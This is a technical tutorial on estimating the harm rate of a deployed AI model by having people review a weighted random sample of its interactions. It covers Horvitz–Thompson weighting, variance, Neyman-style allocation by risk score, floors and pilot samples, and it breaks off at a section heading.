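# Auditing a deployed AI model by sampling its interactions with known inclusion probabilities

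## The estimation problem and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A sampling audit estimates how often a deployed AI model's outputs are harmful by having people review a random sample of its interactions with users. The technique comes from survey statistics, where researchers estimate a total for a whole country or industry from a few thousand households or accounts. Auditors can select suspicious interactions far more often than ordinary ones and still estimate the rate for all traffic, provided they know each interaction's chance of selection.

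An *interaction* is the unit the audit samples and reviews, either a whole conversation or a single model turn. The *harm rate* is the number of interactions per 100,000 in a stated period that meet the audit's definition of harmful. The *review budget* is the number of interactions that people can review in that period, which is small compared with the traffic. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A reviewer who spends three minutes on each interaction can review 160 in an eight-hour day, so a team of six or seven can review about a thousand a day. Testing before release does not make up for this limited review. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, observe that users routinely meet behaviours that never appeared in testing, because deployment puts a model through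 orders of magnitude more interactions than any evaluation can.

An operator may also be able to process each interaction only once, because it lacks the storage to keep every interaction in reviewable form or has promised users to delete it. *A general result for selecting balanced unequal probability samples from a stream* (Tillé, 2019) describes one-pass algorithms, which decide whether to select each unit after examining it and keep no information about the units they don't select. Tillé gives the example of inspectors who thoroughly check a few financial transactions, where a transaction is more likely to be selected if its amount or its index of fraud risk is high. An AI audit can make the same use of a *risk score*, a number that takes little compute and that the operator calculates automatically for every interaction, for instance with a small classifier. The operator can then delete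 the unselected interactions and keep only running counts, most importantly the total number of interactions N, which is the denominator of the rate.

The example throughout is a hypothetical day on which the model handles 1,000,000 interactions. The review budget is 1,000 interactions, and the risk score sorts the day's interactions into three bands.

| Band | Interactions | Harmful | Harmful per 100,000 |
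|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Middle score | 90,000 | 180 | 200 |
| Low score | 900,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Whole day | 1,000,000 | 770 | 77 |

The auditor knows exactly how many interactions are in each band but not how many of them are harmful. The score is useful but not reliable. About 65% of the harmful interactions are in the top 1% of traffic by score, but 95% of the interactions in that band are harmless, and 90 harmful interactions have low scores.

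### What the rate refers to

A figure such as 77 per 100,000 is hard to interpret until the audit has defined the unit it counts, because the choice of unit can change the figure several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those estimates concern distress in users, but the choice of unit also affects rates of harmful outputs. The million interactions of the example day could be turns spread over 100,000 conversations. The conversation-level rate would then be 770 per 100,000 if each of the 770 harmful turns occurred in a different conversation, but 50 per 100,000 if they all occurred in fifty long conversations.

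Some harm is visible only in context, which is a reason to use the conversation as the unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. It also describes warning signs in separate conversations, which even a conversation-level audit would miss. But conversations take longer to review, so the same staff can review fewer of them, and a conversation with one bad turn in eighty counts the same as one with forty bad turns. As a compromise, an audit can count turns while showing the reviewer everything that came before each one.

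The audit also needs a rule for which interactions belong to the reporting period, since some conversations, for example, run past midnight. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use a single reporting day at the image-sharing platform Pinterest and apply the policy definition in effect on that day. A longer period provides more reviews, but the resulting estimate averages over any changes during that period.

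When harm is rare, its estimated rate is especially sensitive to how harm is defined. OpenAI's 2025 report warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers for such rare events, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. On the example day, reviewers who wrongly marked one in a thousand harmless interactions as harmful would add about 100 per 100,000 to a true rate of 77 per 100,000. The formulas below use the reviewers' verdict as the outcome and do not account for its errors.

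An audit can also miss traffic that its data source excludes. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT use in the first quarter of 2026 cover the consumer plans but not Codex or the enterprise and education products. The notes to a public OpenAI dataset of ChatGPT messages list further exclusions: users who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who report an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may matter little for a study of what people use a chatbot for. But a harm audit that left out banned accounts would lose some of the traffic most likely to contain harmful interactions, and weighting the sample afterwards could not recover it.

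Finally, the auditor has to decide whether to count every interaction equally. Dobi and colleagues weight by exposure. If content unit j received Cⱼ views on the day and yⱼ is 1 when it violates the policy and 0 otherwise, their prevalence is Σ Cⱼyⱼ / Σ Cⱼ, the share of views that went to violating content. This suits a platform where a post may have a million viewers or none. Most exchanges with an assistant have one reader, so equal counting is the natural default, but exposure weighting could suit a model whose answers users publish or share. Interactions count equally in the example day.

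### Measuring a rate and finding cases

Reviewers can instead aim to catch as many bad outputs as possible. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by estimated risk cut that to 60.5%. Ranking by each error's correctability and severity as well as by risk caught about as many wrong answers, but reduced the share still uncorrected after review and repair from 88.1% to 71.6%.

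These are good results for a repair queue, but the reviewed answers cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate. About 142 of the 144 answers reviewed under the risk ranking were wrong, compared with half of the whole collection. The auditor cannot correct for this afterwards, because a fixed ranking gives answers below the cutoff no chance of review. Skapars and Manino search differently, by steering simulated conversations towards a chosen behaviour. Their method raised the mean presence of self-harm encouragement in one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 51% to 100%. This shows that the model can encourage self-harm in natural-looking conversations, but not how often it does so with real users.

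On the example day, an auditor who drew all 1,000 reviews at random from the high-score band would expect to find 50 harmful interactions. The raw share in that sample would be 5,000 per 100,000, about 65 times the true rate for the day. Scaling up to the size of the band gives 500 harmful interactions, or 50 per 100,000 of the whole day. That count is correct for the band but omits the 270 harmful interactions outside it. An auditor can sample the high-score band much more heavily than the rest and still estimate the rate for the whole day, but only if every interaction has some chance of being selected.

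### Inclusion probabilities and the estimator

The *inclusion probability* of an interaction, written π, is the chance that it ends up in the sample. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, define it as the total probability of all possible samples that contain the unit. This chance comes from the sampler's random choices. It is not the probability that the interaction is harmful, although an auditor may well use the risk score to set it. The inclusion probabilities of all interactions add up to the expected number of reviews, so a budget of 1,000 reviews limits their sum to 1,000.

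Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, introduced the estimator that now carries their names. Let yᵢ be 1 if interaction i is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let Y be the sum of yᵢ over the whole period, the number of harmful interactions. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of Y is

Ŷ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sampled interactions,

and the estimated harm rate is 100,000 × Ŷ/N. An interaction with a π of 1/50 stands for fifty interactions, itself included; the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls 1/π its design weight. Suppose reviewers on the example day find three harmful interactions, two with a π of 1/20 and one with a π of 1/1,000. The estimate is 20 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,040 harmful interactions, or 104 per 100,000.

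*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) uses this kind of design to check the output of a language model that removes racial information from documents used in charging decisions. Reviewers read each short document with probability 0.0384 and each long one with probability 0.00715, so a short document has a weight of about 26 and a long one a weight of about 140.

The estimator is *unbiased*: its average over all the samples that the sampler could have drawn equals Y. To see this, let sᵢ be 1 if interaction i is in the sample and 0 otherwise, so that the expected value of sᵢ is πᵢ. Then

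E[Ŷ] = E[Σ sᵢyᵢ/πᵢ] = Σ yᵢE[sᵢ]/πᵢ

= Σ yᵢπᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = Y,

with every sum now running over all N interactions. Nothing in these two lines requires the risk score to be accurate, or the sampler to choose interactions independently of one another. A poor score makes the estimate less precise and leaves it unbiased.

The argument requires every π to be positive and known. Harmful interactions with a π of zero drop out of the expected value, as the 270 did above. If the recorded π is wrong, the error carries over into the estimate. For example, if a logging fault discards half of the selected interactions at random without anyone noticing, the true inclusion probabilities are half the recorded ones, and the estimated rate is on average half the true rate.

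Such mistakes are easy to make when selection happens in stages. OpenAI's dataset comes from a table that is already a sample of the traffic, taken at a rate that varies over time. In a pipeline like that, π is the upstream rate when the message arrived multiplied by the auditor's own rate. OpenAI also used to draw conversations uniformly and then one message from each, and it notes that its reported shares shifted somewhat when it began to sample uniformly over messages. Under the older scheme, a message in a forty-message conversation is one-fortieth as likely to be selected as a message that is alone in its conversation. With the right weights, either scheme estimates the share of messages without bias.

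### Variance, and what a uniform sample achieves

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over all possible samples, but an auditor draws only one. How far a single estimate tends to fall from Y depends on the sampling method. The simplest method to analyse is *Poisson sampling*, which selects each interaction independently with probability πᵢ. It suits a stream of interactions because each decision requires only that interaction's πᵢ.

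The indicator sᵢ has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Dividing it by πᵢ divides the variance by πᵢ², which leaves (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, or 1/πᵢ − 1. The tosses are independent, so the variances add. A harmless interaction has yᵢ = 0 and contributes nothing whether or not the sampler picks it. For a yes/no outcome, therefore,

Var(Ŷ) = Σ (1/πᵢ − 1), summed over the harmful interactions in the whole period.

In the formula, a harmful interaction adds more to the variance the lower its π is. One that was certain to reach a reviewer adds nothing, one with a π of 1/2 adds 1, and one with a π of 1/1,000 adds 999. A single harmful interaction with a π of 1/100,000 adds 99,999, which is more than a hundred with a π of 1/1,000 add together. Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, make the general point that small inclusion probabilities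 can make the values y/π vary widely between units. Ideally the harmful interactions would all have a high π, but nobody knows in advance which they are. Ting (2018), in *Adaptive threshold sampling and unbiased estimation*, notes that survey designers never have the quantity of interest when they set the probabilities, and rely on something correlated with it, which here is the risk score.

The baseline is a uniform sample, drawn without using the score, in which every interaction on the example day has a π of 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. About 900 of the 1,000 reviews then go to the low-score band, 90 to the middle and 10 to the high. On average, the sample contains 770 × 0.001 = 0.77 harmful interactions. The variance of Ŷ is 770 × 999 = 769,230, so its standard deviation, called the *standard error* of the estimate, is 877 interactions. That is 88 per 100,000, which is larger than the true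 rate of 77 per 100,000.

The reviewers have a 46% chance of finding no harmful interactions, which gives an estimate of zero. They have a 36% chance of finding one, which gives an estimate of 100 per 100,000; a 14% chance of finding two, which gives 200; and a 4% chance of finding three or more, which gives at least 300. None of these estimates is close to the true rate of 77. A uniform sample would need about 115,000 reviews, more than a hundred times the budget, to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate.

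An auditor cannot compute this variance directly either, because it is a sum over all harmful interactions and the sample holds only some of them. Weighting each sampled term by 1/πᵢ again gives the sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² over the harmful interactions in the sample, which is an unbiased estimate of Var(Ŷ) by the same two-line argument. This estimate is unreliable with so few cases. On the 46% of days when the uniform sample contains nothing harmful, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that there was certainly no harm, although 770 of the day's interactions were harmful.

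Poisson sampling has a practical drawback in that the number of reviews is itself random. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* aimed for 100 documents, 80 short and 20 long, and its coin tosses produced 103, 78 short and 25 long. On the example day the number selected has a standard deviation of about 32, so a team with capacity for exactly 1,000 would fall short about half the time. Skalnes and Oberst recommend designs that fix the size, and show that in large samples fixing it never makes the estimate less precise. Selections then depend on one another, and the variance involves the *joint inclusion probability* πᵢⱼ, the chance that interactions i and j are both in the sample:

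Var(Ŷ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) yᵢyⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ), with πᵢᵢ equal to πᵢ.

Under Poisson sampling, πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ for every pair of different interactions, so the terms with i ≠ j are zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When harm is this rare, fixing the size of a uniform sample has almost no effect on the standard error, which stays at 88 per 100,000.

### Design-based inference

All of these calculations treat the day's outcomes as fixed. Each interaction either met the definition of harmful or did not, and the only randomness is in which interactions are sampled. Statisticians call this *design-based inference*. The alternative, *model-based* or *super-population* inference, treats the interactions as random draws from some distribution and estimates the rate in that distribution. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces both views to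 the beginnings of modern statistics. Bowley in 1926 wrote of a sample from a universe of N persons or things, while Student in 1908 assumed an indefinitely large population and added that it "need not actually exist". Most of statistics followed Student, with survey sampling as the main exception.

The design-based view has a considerable advantage for an audit because the auditor controls the sampler but not the users. Harmful interactions may come in bursts. For example, one persistent user may produce forty in an hour, or a new way of evading the model's safeguards may spread on a forum. A calculation that assumes independent draws from one distribution is wrong on such a day. Bursts do not affect the Poisson variance, which depends only on the π of the interactions that were in fact harmful. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) calls the design-based standard the more demanding of the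 two, because a 95% interval has to cover the truth 95% of the time for each fixed population, not just on average over an assumed distribution of populations.

At the scale of the example, the design-based and model-based approaches give nearly the same standard error. If the million interactions were independent draws from a distribution with a true rate of 77 per 100,000, the day's rate would vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2.8 per 100,000. In Skalnes and Oberst's analysis, the variances from the population model and the sampling add, so the total standard error for the uniform sample rises from 87.71 to 87.75. The difference becomes large only when reviewers read most of the traffic. If they read all of it, the design-based standard error would be zero and the model-based one would still be 2.8.

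A design-based estimate for Tuesday describes only that day's interactions. Rubin-Bleuer and Schiopu Kratina (2005) state in *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference* that inference that stays with the finite population is limited to that population. To apply Tuesday's rate to Wednesday or to a different set of users, an auditor has to assume something about how the interactions arise.

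The model's propensities are also distinct from Tuesday's harm rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful output to a specified query, and finds queries for which harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. If users sent such a query a hundred times on Tuesday and received only harmless answers, it would contribute nothing to Tuesday's harm rate, even though each attempt carried some risk of a harmful answer.

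Even describing Tuesday's interactions requires some modelling when the reviews are imperfect. Rubin-Bleuer and Schiopu Kratina give nonresponse and measurement error as examples, and both can occur in an audit. If reviewers abandon 50 of their 1,000 interactions because the conversations are too long or too distressing, the probability that an interaction yields a finished review is no longer the π that the sampler recorded, and the abandoned interactions may well be harmful more often than the rest.

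## Setting inclusion probabilities under a fixed review budget

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased for any positive, known inclusion probabilities, so an auditor can choose them to make the estimate more precise. On the example day, 1,000 reviews give a standard error of 88 per 100,000 under uniform sampling. Using the risk score well can lower that to 48, but an allocation that looks sensible and finds forty times as much harm can raise it to 93.

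### The variance-minimising rule

Under Poisson sampling, the variance of Ŷ is the sum of 1/πᵢ − 1 over the harmful interactions. The auditor does not know which interactions those are, but may be able to estimate pᵢ, the probability that interaction i is harmful given its risk score. Putting these probabilities in place of the unknown outcomes gives the variance that the auditor should expect:

Σ pᵢ(1/πᵢ − 1), summed over all N interactions.

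The task is to make this small while the πᵢ add up to the review budget n. Raising πᵢ by a small amount d lowers the sum by about d × pᵢ/πᵢ². If that gain is larger for interaction i than for interaction j, the auditor can reduce the variance by moving a little probability from j to i. No such move helps once pᵢ/πᵢ² is the same for every interaction, which happens when

πᵢ = n√pᵢ / Σⱼ√pⱼ.

An interaction that is four times as likely to be harmful should therefore have twice the chance of review.

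This is a version of *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys that divide a population into groups, or strata, and draw a fixed number of units from each. If band h contains N_h interactions and the outcome has standard deviation S_h within it, the band should receive

n_h = n × N_hS_h / Σ N_kS_k

reviews, where the sum runs over all the bands. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. For a yes/no outcome, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), slightly less than √p. The two rules differ because a band in which everything is harmful has no uncertainty when the number of reviews is fixed, whereas under Poisson sampling the number selected from it still varies. The difference is negligible for rare harm. Even in the high-score band, where p is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.218 and √p is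 0.224.

An inclusion probability cannot exceed one, so if the formula gives some interactions a higher value, the auditor reviews all of them and applies the formula again to the rest with the remaining budget. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of the rule that suits a stream, in which each interaction gets π = σ/τ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome given everything known before review. Values above one are set to one, and values below a chosen minimum are raised to that minimum. The constant τ is chosen so that the average π equals the share of traffic that people can review. Every interaction has a score, so the operator can find τ from unreviewed traffic. On the example day, the formula would call for reviewing the whole high-score band only at a budget of about 70,000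 reviews, far above the actual budget.

The formula also assumes that all reviews take the same amount of time. When review times differ between bands, the auditor divides each band's S_h by the square root of the time per review in that band. If high-score conversations took four times as long to read as the others, their share of the sample relative to the other bands would halve.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 reviews

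The table compares a uniform sample with two allocations that use the score. The counts are averages under Poisson sampling, and every interaction within a band has the same π.

| Allocation | Reviews in high / middle / low band | Harmful interactions found | Variance of Ŷ from each band, in thousands | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 / 90 / 900 | 0.77 | 500 / 180 / 90 | 88 |
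| Concentrated | 600 / 300 / 100 | 30.6 | 8 / 54 / 810 | 93 |
| Near-optimal | 143 / 265 / 592 | 7.7 | 34 / 61 / 137 | 48 |

The near-optimal row follows Neyman's formula for fixed counts, which differs from the exact Poisson optimum by only a few reviews per band.

The concentrated allocation finds the most harm but gives the worst estimate of the rate. It assigns only 100 reviews to the 900,000 interactions in the low-score band, so each review stands for 9,000 interactions. The 90 harmful interactions in that band produce 93% of the variance. Reviewers find one of them on about one day in a hundred, and the estimate then jumps by 900 per 100,000. On the other days the estimates look good, centring on 68 per 100,000 with a spread of only 25, but they contain almost no information about nine-tenths of the traffic. If the low-score band held 900 harmful interactions instead of 90, the true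 rate would be 158 per 100,000, and reviewers would still find no harm in that band on nine days in ten.

Sampling interactions in proportion to their probability of harm estimates the rate no more precisely than uniform sampling, even when the predictions are perfect. The concentrated allocation is close to proportional. An exactly proportional allocation would use 649, 234 and 117 reviews and find about 33 harmful interactions, with exactly the same variance as the uniform sample. Under uniform sampling, πᵢ is n/N, so the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ is (N/n)Σpᵢ. Under proportional sampling, πᵢ is npᵢ/Σpⱼ, so each of the N terms equals Σpⱼ/n, and they add up to the same total. The square-root rule makes each interaction's inclusion probability proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities under these two designs.

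Under the optimal allocation, most reviews still go to the low-score band because it is so large. A high-score interaction is 500 times as likely to be harmful as a low-score one, so its inclusion probability should be √500, or about 22, times as high. But there are 90 times as many low-score interactions, so the low-score band gets 90/22, or about four, times as many reviews. At this allocation, one more review lowers the variance by 230 to 245 whichever band it goes to. Under the concentrated allocation, one more review lowers the variance by 14 in the high-score band and by 8,100 in the low-score band.

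Reviewers may find this work discouraging, because with 592 reviews a day in the low-score band, they would find something harmful about once every 17 days. But the long runs of harmless interactions are the main evidence that the band's harm rate is low.

Even the best allocation gives a standard error of 48 on a rate of 77, which is too imprecise for most uses of a daily figure. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 35,000 reviews under the square-root rule and about 115,000 under uniform sampling.

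### How accurate the predicted probabilities must be

The rule requires each band's harm rate, which the audit is meant to estimate, but rough values are good enough. Suppose the auditor believes that the low-score band's rate is 1 per 100,000 when it is really 10 per 100,000. The formula then gives that band 312 reviews instead of 592, and the standard error rises from 48 to 56. Overestimating the rate tenfold has the same effect on the standard error. A hundredfold error in either direction raises it to 83, which eliminates nearly all of the gain over uniform sampling.

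The main danger is giving an interaction that turns out to be harmful an inclusion probability close to zero, which can make the estimate's variance very large. Zrnic and Candès (2024) encountered this problem in *Active Statistical Inference*, where they used a predictive model's uncertainty to choose which items people should label, a method closely related to sampling by a grader's uncertainty. The problem arises when the model is almost certain but wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated it in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate approval of a candidate's messaging. When they trained the predictive model on little data, sampling by its uncertainty gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling.

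### Floors, mixing and missing scores

The simplest protection is a *floor*, a minimum inclusion probability that applies to every interaction whatever its score. Mixing is another way to get one. The auditor assigns a share m of the budget to uniform sampling and the rest to the score-driven rule, so that

π = (1 − m) × π_score + m × n/N.

Every π is then at least mn/N, so the variance is at most about 1/m times that of a uniform sample. If m is one half, the standard error on the example day cannot exceed 124 per 100,000, however misleading the score is.

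Mixing a score-driven allocation with a uniform one reduces precision only slightly when the score is good, and improves it a great deal when the score-driven rule is too aggressive. An equal mix of the concentrated and uniform allocations gives 305, 195 and 500 reviews. Its standard error is 51, close to the optimum, and reviewers find 15.7 harmful interactions a day, twice as many as under the near-optimal allocation. A team that wants examples of harm as well as a rate could reasonably choose this mixture.

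Li and colleagues also consider geometric mixing, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities and rescales the result to the budget. It was the most precise of the three kinds of mixing they compared on the election survey, and they recommend it as the default. An audit should still add a floor, because geometric mixing leaves a probability of zero at zero.

Li and colleagues use labels from an initial period to choose how much uniform sampling to mix in. They estimate the prediction error for each item and search for the mixture with the smallest estimated variance. If the sampling rule is already proportional to the estimated error, a search that relies on the same estimates will always select no mixing. They avoid this by choosing the mixture that does best when the error estimates are wrong in the most damaging way, using cross-validation to limit how wrong the estimates are assumed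 to be. In their experiments, the uniform share was large when labels were few and shrank as the estimates improved.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, go further and learn the whole curve that turns an uncertainty score into an inclusion probability. They tested it on chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. When combined with a model's predicted labels, each label they collected was worth nearly three uniformly sampled labels used without predictions. Fitting such a curve takes examples of the outcome across the range of scores, and an audit of rare harm has few of these, so three or four bands and a floor are more realistic. Pinterest's weights have an adjustable exponent on the score and a small added constant that serves as the floor. An exponent of one half would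 give the square-root rule if the score were an accurate probability.

Some interactions will have no score, for example because the classifier timed out or could not read an attached file. Excluding them would set their π to zero. Dobi and colleagues instead fill in a value such as the day's median score, so that new content can still be sampled. This keeps the estimate unbiased but may be inefficient. On the example day, the median interaction is in the low-score band, where π is 1/1,520 under the near-optimal allocation. If 10,000 further interactions had no score and 100 of them were harmful, sampling them at that rate would add 152,000 to the variance, more than the whole low-score band contributes. Unscored interactions are often unusual, so it is safer to give them their own band with a higher inclusion probability.

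### Learning the rule from a pilot sample

An auditor with no earlier labels can begin with a uniform pilot sample and use it to estimate the harm rate in each band. Published pilots are usually far too small to do this for rare harm. For example, Gao and colleagues sample uniformly in their experiments until they have at least 30 labels. On the example day, 30 uniformly sampled interactions would include 0.02 harmful ones on average.

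Choi and colleagues take ten labels from each stratum. They add half a case to the count and one to the sample size so that no estimated standard deviation is zero. Zero out of ten, for example, becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5%. This approach is sensible for measuring the accuracy of a model that is wrong a fifth of the time. With the example day's rates, however, there is a 59% chance that ten reviews per band would find no harm. All three bands would then get the same estimate of 4.5%, and the formula would divide the remaining reviews almost exactly as a uniform sample does.

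A pilot is useful only if it finds some harm. Thirty days of uniform sampling at 1,000 reviews a day would find about 23 harmful interactions: 15 with high scores, 5 with middle scores and 3 with low ones. Those counts are rough but would be adequate, because a tenfold error makes little difference. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) supports larger pilots when the outcome is uncommon. It simulated sampling online comments stratified by a classifier's score, and an allocation learned from a pilot performed better than equal numbers per stratum. Additional pilot labels helped when prevalence was low but were partly wasted when it was high. The setting it studied had a prevalence of 5.9%, more than seventy times the example day's harm rate.

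A learned rule can still do worse than uniform sampling. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimated how people in different age groups rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. After an initial uniform sample, the researchers directed human labelling towards the groups where they expected a language model's ratings to be least accurate. With GPT-5.2's ratings, this reduced the error for people aged 50 and over from 13.63 to 11.23 percentage points on politeness and from 5.64 to 5.24 on offensiveness. But the average error across age groups rose from 6.35 to 7.10 points on politeness and from 3.86 to 6.04 on offensiveness. These are averages over only 20 trials, so the smaller differences may be noise. An audit that uses one sample for several estimates has the same problem, because the best allocation for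 one estimate may be poor for another.

The pilot's labels also need careful handling in the final estimate. Suppose an auditor reviews ten interactions per band, gives more reviews to the bands where harm turned up, and then averages all the labels in each band. Where the pilot found an unusually large amount of harm, the many later reviews dilute it. Where the pilot happened to find none, few later reviews follow, and the low figure stands. The pooled estimate is therefore too low on average. Choi and colleagues remove this bias by counting the pilot interactions only for themselves and using the later sample to estimate everything else in the band:

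estimated harmful share of band h = [X_h + (N_h − m_h)r_h] / N_h,

where X_h is the number of harmful interactions in the band's pilot, m_h is the size of that pilot, and r_h is the harmful share in the later sample. In a band of 900,000 interactions, a pilot of ten then adds practically nothing to the estimate, and its cost is pure overhead.

An audit that runs every day can avoid most of that cost by using labels from earlier days to set today's probabilities. Gao and colleagues prove that weighting by 1/π remains unbiased when π depends on all past labels, as long as the system sets π for each interaction before anyone sees that interaction's label. Earlier samples remain just as useful for estimates of their own days, but their labels become a worse guide for setting new probabilities as the score's relation to harm weakens.

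### What to record at selection

When the sampler selects an interaction, it should store the interaction's π, its score, the version of the classifier that produced the score, and the version of the sampling rule. Dobi and colleagues store their sampler's threshold so that they can recover approximate inclusion probabilities later.

Recomputing π afterwards from a newer score can bias the estimate badly. Suppose a reviewer finds harm in a low-score interaction whose π was 1/1,520. The operator adds it to the classifier's training data, and the retrained classifier gives it a high score. Recomputing π from the new score would give 1/70, so the interaction would add 70 to the estimated count instead of 1,520. Retraining tends to raise the scores of harmful interactions that the earlier classifier missed, so the estimate would consistently be too low.

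### Effective sample size

Unequal weights can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this is *Kish's effective sample size*, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With weights wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, it is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², summed over the sampled interactions.

Kish's effective sample size equals the number of reviews when all weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, notes that the formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. A score-driven audit violates this assumption by design. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* similarly cautions that Kish derived his measure for weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency.

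Li and colleagues define effective sample size as the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same variance. The two definitions give very different values on the example day.

| Allocation of 1,000 reviews | Kish's effective sample size | Uniform reviews with the same standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Concentrated | 123 | 883 |
| Half concentrated, half uniform | 602 | 2,945 |
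| Near-optimal | 715 | 3,306 |

The near-optimal allocation more than triples the value of the reviews, but by Kish's measure it wastes more than a quarter of them. Spencer's correction for correlated weights raises the effective sample size only from 715 to 734. In its simple form, the correction assumes that the scatter of outcomes around a fitted line is unrelated to the weights, but rare yes/no harm varies far more among high-score interactions than among low-score ones.

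Kish's figure still correctly describes how well the same sample measures a harm that the risk score does not predict at all. Suppose the score detects encouragement of self-harm, and the auditor also wants the rate of bad financial advice, which is equally common overall but spread evenly across the bands. The standard error of that estimate would be 88 per 100,000 with a uniform sample, 104 with the near-optimal allocation, and 250 with the concentrated allocation.

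Dobi and colleagues show Kish's measure on their dashboards and use it when they set up a new metric. They run pilots with and without the risk score, then maximise the number of violations in the sample while keeping the effective sample size above a target calculated from the precision they need. This constraint guards against over-concentration, but it can also rule out a good design. For the precision that the near-optimal allocation achieves on the example day, the target would be about 3,300, yet Kish's measure can never exceed the 1,000 reviews in the budget. Minimising the estimated standard error is more direct, provided that the pilot contains enough harm to estimate that error.

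### When unequal sampling is worth its complexity

Choi and colleagues tested three allocations by simulating audits of language models on questions with known answers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and rated how likely each answer was to be correct, from 1 to 100. The main results are for GPT-5.5, which got 80.54% of 8,000 questions right. They divided its answers into strata by this rating, starting with five equal ranges and merging neighbours until each stratum held at least 25 answers. They then sampled answers within each stratum, looked up whether those were correct, and estimated the overall accuracy. They repeated this 5,000 times for each allocation and budget.

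With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum received the same number of labels, 2.46 when labels were proportional to stratum size, and 2.41 under oracle Neyman allocation, which uses the true standard deviations that a real auditor would not have. All three estimates were essentially unbiased, although many of the models tested were overconfident. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would have an error of about 2.76 points. Equal allocation was much worse than this because it put most of the labels in small strata. Proportional allocation achieved nearly all of the available gain.

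*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. It recommends starting with proportional sampling within score strata. Unequal allocation helped more in some cases, but it increased the error when human judgements varied despite confident scores. An allocation learned from a pilot and then adjusted towards the score-only allocation improved on the latter for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight preference comparisons.

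This advice does not carry over to rare harm. On the example day, stratifying by score with proportional allocation lowers the standard error only from 88 to 86, while Neyman allocation lowers it to 48. Equal allocation, the worst choice in the study by Choi and colleagues, gives 55. Allocation matters more here because the outcome's standard deviation differs more between strata. If a model's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% across strata, the standard deviation ranges only from 0.50 to 0.22, whereas in the example's bands it ranges from 0.01 to 0.22. Gao and colleagues show that, for an estimator that also uses predictions, the variance saved relative to uniform sampling is proportional to the variance of σ across interactions when no floor or cap applies.

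The gain also depends on how much harm the score leaves in the low-score band. The example's score places 65% of the harm in the top 1% of traffic and 12% in the bottom 90%. If a weaker score placed 10% of the harm in the top 1% and left 70% in the bottom 90%, the best allocation would have a standard error of 84. That gain would hardly justify a system for computing, storing and checking millions of inclusion probabilities, when a uniform sample needs only one. If a stronger score placed 95% of the harm in the top 1% and left 1% in the bottom 90%, the best allocation would have a standard error of 22.

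## Samplers that decide on each interaction as it arrives

A sampler uses each interaction's inclusion probability to decide whether to select it for review. Deciding on arrival suits human review because people can start reading a selected interaction at once. It also lets the operator discard the other interactions without storing them. A sampler that keeps its selection provisional until the end of the day may drop an interaction that somebody has already reviewed. When the audit samples whole conversations, a conversation counts as arriving when it ends, because its risk score, and therefore its inclusion probability π, may depend on all of it.

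On the example day, about 12 interactions arrive per second, and the sampler selects one roughly every 86 seconds.

### Poisson sampling

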